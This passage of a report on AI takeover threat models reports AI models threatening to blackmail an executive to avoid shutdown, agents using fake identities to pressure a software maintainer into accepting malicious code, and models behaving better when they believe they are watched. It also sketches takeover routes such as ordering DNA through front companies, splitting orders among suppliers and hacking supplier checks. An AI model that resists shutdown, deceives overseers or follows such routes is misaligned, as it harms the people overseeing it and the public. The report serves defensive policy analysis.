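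AI can also persuade people to give away small sums. In the last part of the contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7. However, the canvassers had to type and might have done better in person. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what people gave.

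Signing a petition or giving away part of £1 is a small sacrifice. The AI in a takeover story may need a particular engineer to disable a safeguard, risk prison and tell nobody. An AI that switches one vote in 25 can find 40 supporters among 1,000 voters, but even if the same rate applied to the engineer, it would have only a 4 percent chance of persuading them. It may also get only one attempt, because an engineer who refuses can raise the alarm.

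The best evidence comes from fraud, because no ethical experiment could ask people to commit serious crimes. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The criminals had told him that the transaction was confidential. They got a particular person to do something very costly and keep quiet about it, but only because he thought he was following orders. Humans planned the fraud, and it depended more on convincing impersonation than on persuasive argument. He discovered it soon afterwards, when he checked with head office.

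### Attention and attachment

The British participants talked for nine minutes on average, but they had signed up for paid research, and people outside an experiment can close the window. Rand describes getting people to engage with a chatbot in the first place as a high bar, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. An AI might also have trouble reaching its targets if websites and messaging services check who is using them.

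This is a serious obstacle for a political campaign trying to interest voters in its chatbot, but a smaller one for a misaligned AI that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The researchers who oversee an AI are also paid to read what it writes, often for much longer than nine minutes. They know it may be trying to persuade them, but in the experiments so far, labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive.

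Much less is known about what happens over months of conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, notes that it is still unclear how small changes in belief build up when nobody is openly trying to persuade. In its experiment, models persuaded best when the position they were told to defend matched their usual leaning. A model with a leaning its developers hadn't noticed might therefore push users in that direction more effectively than in any other.

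The quiz is the closest thing to a test of repeated persuasion, but it lasted only ten questions. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly when Claude was promoting wrong answers. An AI that gave consistently good advice might keep its lead or gain influence over time, as a trusted doctor or friend does, but nobody has measured this.

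There is better evidence that people become attached to chatbots. In a 2025 study, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. This doesn't show that heavier use was the cause, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

Users' attachment to a model has already affected a company's decision about it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that within days it gave paying customers access to the old model again. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February despite further protests. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the protests. Its users' affection kept it available for about six more months, which suggests that a model could gain some protection from shutdown by being pleasant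 to talk to, without persuading anyone.

### Threats and false identities

An AI can also put pressure on people without changing their minds. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one test, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some other models made the threat much less often.

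The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to protect itself, and they knew of no case of blackmail by a model in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 also made the threat in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed model would blackmail someone.

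The test measured whether models would make a threat, not whether it would work, since no real executive received one. Writing a threatening email takes only ordinary skill. The hard part is finding a damaging secret, and the researchers supplied it. Blackmail is also risky for an AI that needs to stay hidden, because the victim has a strong reason to tell somebody.

On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. They had also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code.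 Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, adds that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

The agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters, so the conditions were more permissive than those most users get, but nobody had told the agents to target the maintainer. In October AISI published a further report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on the model responsible, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

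People have used this kind of pressure successfully. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and hid a back door in it. Accounts that were probably fake had complained to the overworked volunteer who maintained it that he was too slow and should hand over to someone else. That operation took more than two years, whereas the agents in AISI's test tried something similar within a single evaluation. Their attempt was faster and took less effort, but that doesn't make it more skilful than the human one.

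It is unclear whether models are becoming more willing to do this. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays can't show whether the newer models have better values or just behave better when they think someone is watching, as an AI waiting for a safe moment to act would.

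## What each answer implies for defending institutions

A government with a limited budget might spend it on catching corrupt officials or on stockpiling vaccines. Which does more to prevent an AI takeover depends on the route a misaligned AI would take and what it would do if a defence blocked that route.

### What a defence is worth

Imagine 100 takeover attempts that would all succeed if nobody strengthened any defences. Let *p* be the share of them that pass through whatever a new defence guards, and *s* the share of those that it stops. Some of the stopped attempts succeed anyway by another route, and *m* is the share that do. The defence then prevents a share of all attempts equal to

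*ps* − *psm* = *ps*(1 − *m*).

The table applies this to two invented worlds. In one, 80 percent of the danger comes through people and 20 percent through technology, and in the other the figures are reversed. "Shared" defences protect things an AI might need on either route, such as rented computers.

| Defences | They guard (*p*) | They stop (*s*) | Succeed another way (*m*) | Prevented if 80% runs through people | Prevented if 20% does |
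|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the social route | 80% or 20% | 30% | 50% | 12 | 3 |
| Against the engineering route | 20% or 80% | 30% | 50% | 3 | 12 |
| Shared | 60% | 20% | 25% | 9 | 9 |

Someone who knew which world we live in would choose the specialised defence for it. But someone who thought the two worlds equally likely would do better with the shared defence, because they would expect either specialised one to prevent only 7.5 attempts on average.

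The results depend heavily on *m*. If nine in ten of the stopped attempts succeeded another way, the social defences would prevent only 2.4 attempts in 100, even in the first world. An AI with both kinds of skill could pick whichever route people had neglected. But if a takeover requires both social and engineering success, every attempt must pass both sets of defences, and a blocked AI has no other route. Either specialised defence would then prevent 30 attempts in 100, regardless of how the danger was divided.

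Defences are also more effective in combination. Suppose a government adopts both specialised packages, and an AI that switches routes has the same 30 percent chance of being stopped on the second route. Together the packages prevent 19.5 attempts in either world, more than the 15 we get by adding their separate effects.

### Sorting the measures

| Measure | Route it acts on | What it makes harder |
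|---|---|---|
| Bribery and fraud controls | Social | Buying officials, moving money through front companies |
| Proof of identity | Social | Posing as a colleague, or as thousands of different people |
| Checks on who commands armed forces | Social | Taking over an army through one person or one computer |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Social | Keeping insiders quiet |
| Pandemic defences | Engineering | Killing or threatening people with a disease |
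| Hardened infrastructure | Engineering | Cutting off power, water or food |
| Screening of DNA orders | Both | Getting dangerous biological material made |
| Customer checks at laboratories and cloud providers | Both | Buying laboratory work or computing power under a false name |
| Computer security | Both | Escaping, stealing money, disabling the other defences |

Protecting whistleblowers makes it more likely that somebody reports the AI. Suppose 10 percent of the people an AI approaches agree to help and 1 percent report it. The AI then has a 39 percent chance of recruiting ten helpers before the first report. If better protection doubled the reporting rate to 2 percent, that chance would fall to 16 percent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't protect a banker or an army officer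 who receives a strange request.

Identity checks would help against frauds like the one at Arup, but they would do little against an adviser like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which doesn't hide that it is an AI.

Soldiers can refuse a plotter's orders, and checks on military command are meant to restore that restraint when machines replace them. Weapons could be programmed to carry out only orders that several officers had approved, so a plotter would have to win over several people. But an AI that had written the weapons' software might not need the officers' approval.

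Some of the measures defend against more than one route to takeover. A disease like Sable's would kill fewer people in a country that could quickly make its own treatments, and that country would be less likely to come to depend on the AI for a cure. Pandemic defences would also make it harder for an AI to rule by threatening an outbreak.

Many engineering defences would be worth having even if no AI ever tried to take over. Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction, recommends in Scientific American that countries reduce their nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. His measures would do more to prevent extinction than takeover, since an AI could gain control without using nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases or pathogens.

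Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, divide biological defence into prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. They treat attribution, which means finding out who was behind an attack, as a way to deter attackers. Attribution might work well against an AI that is still hiding, because people could switch the AI off once they knew what it had done, but it would not deter an AI that people could no longer switch off. Detection may be weak in any case, since FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

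### What DNA suppliers and cloud companies check

In Yudkowsky's beaker story, the AI orders its ingredients from a commercial laboratory. Biologists routinely buy DNA this way. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it back. The company can compare the sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it can check who the customer is. Until recently, companies largely decided for themselves whether to run these checks.

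On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory must refuse jobs that a screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

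It doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who spend private money, which would include an AI using a front company. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending when NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published its analysis in November. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and adds that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers.

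Biologists have found other gaps. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that someone could avoid notice by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't apply to DNA printers already in use. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals.

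Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures were exactly met and screening suppliers were as good as the rest at recognising danger, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 28 percent chance of getting through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Three such orders sent to three different suppliers would all get through about 2 percent of the time. But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could use only those. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

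Even perfect screening might not stop the beaker plan, because screeners look for sequences linked to known pathogens and toxins, and the proteins for a microscopic factory might look like neither. NTI wants the government to test screeners on AI-designed sequences, which would help if the designs do something recognisably harmful. Asking who the customer is and what the order is for would be more useful against a completely new kind of machine, though an unwitting helper with a real laboratory and a plausible project might still pass.

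An escaped AI also needs computers to run on. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres to get a licence before using controlled chips to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop customers from using remote computing to get around export limits.

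This rule is based on nationality, so it would apply to a Chinese laboratory renting chips in Malaysia but not to an AI that rented them through an American front company with no foreign owner. To detect the AI, a cloud provider would have to find out who actually controls the account and what the customer is running. Neither check would help if the AI stayed on its developer's servers and faked its assigned work, because it would have no customer account.

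All these checks run on computers, so an AI that could break into a supplier's systems might approve its own order. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports that members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 to improve federal cyber protection for biotechnology. Biotechnology has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own, and the sponsors want the government to protect it as if it had one.

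### Whether defences can keep pace

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people could defend themselves much better than *AI 2027* suggests. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He asks what would happen if both sides had advanced AI.

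*AI 2027* ends with diseases that spread quietly through the major cities before the AI triggers them. Buterin's reply starts with *R*₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. He guesses that cleaner air could divide it by 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Together these would divide it by 18. Measles has an *R*₀ of about 15, so with these defenses each case would lead to an average of 0.83 new ones, and an outbreak would die out.

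That calculation assumes the measures reach everyone. If only half of infections happened in places with clean air, better air would divide the total by 1.6 instead of 4, and all three measures together would divide it by about 7. Each case of measles would then cause about two more, so the outbreak would grow. An AI could also design something more contagious than measles, or release several diseases at once. Buterin thinks much better figures are possible, and even if the measures couldn't stop an outbreak, they would slow it.

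He is similarly hopeful about computer security. If only the attacker has an AI that finds flaws in software, the attacker wins for a while, but once everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before release. He proposes that people defend themselves against superhuman persuasion with AI systems that run on their own devices and serve their interests, so that each persuader faces a person plus an AI nearly as clever as itself. Not everyone would need this protection immediately, so it could go first to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

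Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but he thinks a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI expecting to be deleted might prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. Deterrence wouldn't work on such an AI, but the AI would have to act early, perhaps while it was still weak enough for ordinary defences to stop it.

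The plan depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public discussion so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Two of the three conditions concern institutions and what people believe, even though the attack is biological, because air filters don't protect a country whose health ministry switches them off on the AI's advice.

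Buterin also recognises that defence works badly if one AI can pull far ahead of its rivals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead grows. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, after which one AI can find every further improvement before its rivals do. His argument is therefore weakest in the kind of world Yudkowsky expects.

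Other writers on AI risk doubt that defenders would act in time even if their technology were good enough. The history of DNA screening supports them. The American government first published voluntary guidance in 2010, and sixteen years later its binding policy covers only part of the market. That policy came fifteen months after the deadline in the president's order. Defenders also need consent and legal authority, which an attacker could ignore. An AI defending a city would need the owners' consent to install filters in their buildings, and it couldn't legally repair a stranger's insecure computer.

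Buterin accepts that many of his measures look unrealistic at today's pace, but answers that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, but it leaves out that the factories go up so quickly because two governments, each frightened of the other, waive their regulations. To build defences at the same speed, they would have to become as frightened of their own AI, which would be advising them not to worry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave problems like these to future AI systems and should begin preparing now.

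Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience for a different reason. They doubt that AI will suddenly become uncontrollable, so they expect institutions to have time to adapt. They would rather improve society's general ability to absorb shocks than restrict who may have powerful AI, because restrictions concentrate the technology in a few hands and can fail all at once. To stop AI-written scam emails, for example, they would rely on email providers and browsers, since the AI that writes a message can't distinguish a scam from ordinary marketing. Resilience works well against frequent, survivable attacks because defenders can learn from them, but it gives less protection against a first attack that nobody recovers from.

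### Law before the AI exists

Yudkowsky thinks defences against a superintelligence would fail and that the only useful protection is to prevent anyone from building one. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he proposes a treaty requiring countries to gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and use them only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would destroy it with conventional weapons.

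Yudkowsky insists that the law must apply everywhere. If one American state stops a coal-fired power station, the world warms slightly less, but if a country bans large data centres while Iceland allows them, a superintelligence built in Iceland can kill people in both. He thinks shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death without saving anybody. Likewise, he thinks that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, its owners would replace him. He argues that attacking an executive would also fail to stop AI development, and would turn people against the cause.

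In the earlier formula, Yudkowsky believes *m* is close to 1 for any partial ban, since whatever one country prevents will happen in another. For a universal ban, *p* is 100 percent, because every AI takeover requires somebody to build the AI first.

His argument depends on delay being worth very little. Buterin disagrees. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty, because people would have more time to prepare. A partial ban could also give people time to negotiate a universal one. But it might do harm if it moved the research to a more secretive country, so whether a ban helps depends on where the researchers and chips would go.

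Yudkowsky argues that a treaty could work without a world dictatorship, citing nuclear weapons, which have spread more slowly than many people in the 1940s and 1950s feared. But the world has survived nine nuclear powers, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning it would not survive even one superintelligence, so his treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one. A treaty on chips might manage this more easily, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Buterin also suggests a treaty on advanced hardware, and notes that much of the technology for verifying it would improve computer security as well.

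Yudkowsky's plan relies on institutions as heavily as Buterin's. The treaty needs inspectors who refuse bribes, governments that keep their promises under commercial pressure, and scientists who can report a secret project without losing their jobs. Someone who believes an AI needs only superhuman engineering to take over can therefore still have strong reasons to care about corruption and whistleblowers.

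### Different hopes call for different measures

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive and asks what each would require. In the first, nobody finds out how to build extremely powerful AI. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do give it a reason to destroy us.

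| Survival story | Main difficulty | Measures it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Progress has been rapid and well funded | Prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Countries and companies are racing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | People and AI compete for resources and control | Alignment research; treating AI systems as partners |
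| Oversight | Small risks add up over centuries | Tools to detect and disable misaligned AI |

Each story works like a layer of protection, and humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Raising any one of them to 75 percent would halve that, so on these figures it makes sense to work on whichever layer is easiest to improve. Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AI systems govern the world but leave people largely free to run their own lives. This report counts that loss of control as takeover, so the chance of takeover would be higher than the chance of destruction.

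Buterin's plan doesn't fit neatly into any of the stories. In his world, a misaligned AI exists and nobody has disabled it, but its attacks keep failing because other AI systems oppose it and cities are well protected. Cappelen and colleagues treat a lasting stalemate between rival AI systems as a borderline case of oversight, and expect it to break down eventually. If the world's defences had a 99 percent chance of holding each year, they would have only about an even chance of lasting 69 years. This is a strong objection to relying on defences forever, but they might need to last only until people learn to align AI or agree on a ban.

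The second story implies that preventing an accident could lead to a worse disaster. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. As a result, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would do, and many accidents wouldn't lead to a ban anyway. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. But Cappelen and colleagues think people who hope for a ban should prepare to make use of accidents. They also see a reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage over laws that require a licence in advance.

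The same problem could affect societal defences. If banks and DNA suppliers quietly block an AI's takeover attempts, the public may conclude that AI is safe. A defence that records and publishes what it blocks could avoid much of this, since a near-accident can also persuade people to support a ban, according to Cappelen and colleagues. Many companies would rather keep such incidents private, so someone would probably have to require reporting.

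### If technology alone is enough

Even if an AI could win through engineering alone, protecting institutions could still matter before the last step in the beaker story. People who conclude that it would be pointless overlook those earlier steps. They are right about the last step, because a molecular machine would work the same way whether or not a country had honest judges.

An AI without its own laboratory or factories must first get what it needs from people. Suppose every takeover attempt depends on a new technology, and 70 percent of attempts need outside suppliers. If suppliers' checks on customers stop a fifth of those attempts, and half of the stopped attempts can proceed another way, the checks prevent 7 attempts in 100. Rules about identity and record-keeping would then provide a modest benefit even if no AI persuaded anyone of anything important.

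Checks can also help by slowing down an AI that they don't stop. Suppose a hidden AI has a 3 percent chance of being discovered each month. If a refused order delays it by a year while it looks for another supplier, it has a 31 percent chance of being discovered in that time. The delay helps much less if nobody is looking for the AI, or if a company that finds something suspicious doesn't report it. It also helps only if people can still switch the AI off when they find it.

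The first AI to attempt a takeover may not be capable of succeeding. Developers replace their models every few months, so a misaligned model may act early rather than wait and be replaced. Such an attempt would probably be clumsy, and a bank, a laboratory or a security team might catch it. The response would then depend on whether officials heard about the attempt, believed it had happened and could agree on what to do. The more convinced people are that a later AI could win by engineering alone, the more they should want institutions that take a failed early attempt seriously.

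Before any of this, people decide whether to build the AI and what to connect it to. In *AI 2027*, fear of a Chinese rival and the company's own interests are enough to make a committee keep Agent-4 running, so Agent-4 doesn't have to charm its members. An AI that is bad at persuasion may still have owners who are very good at it, with money for lobbyists and a product that voters like. Rules on bribery and conflicts of interest, along with independent scientific advice, affect the decision to build and connect the AI, however it would later use its power.

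The claim that institutions are useless therefore holds in a narrower case. In this case, the AI's makers have already given it a robotic laboratory, so it needs no suppliers. It then becomes vastly more capable within days, without any earlier failure to warn people, and needs no help from anyone afterwards. Banks, courts and health ministries could do little at that point. The institutions that could have helped are the ones that allowed the makers to train the AI and connect it to the laboratory.
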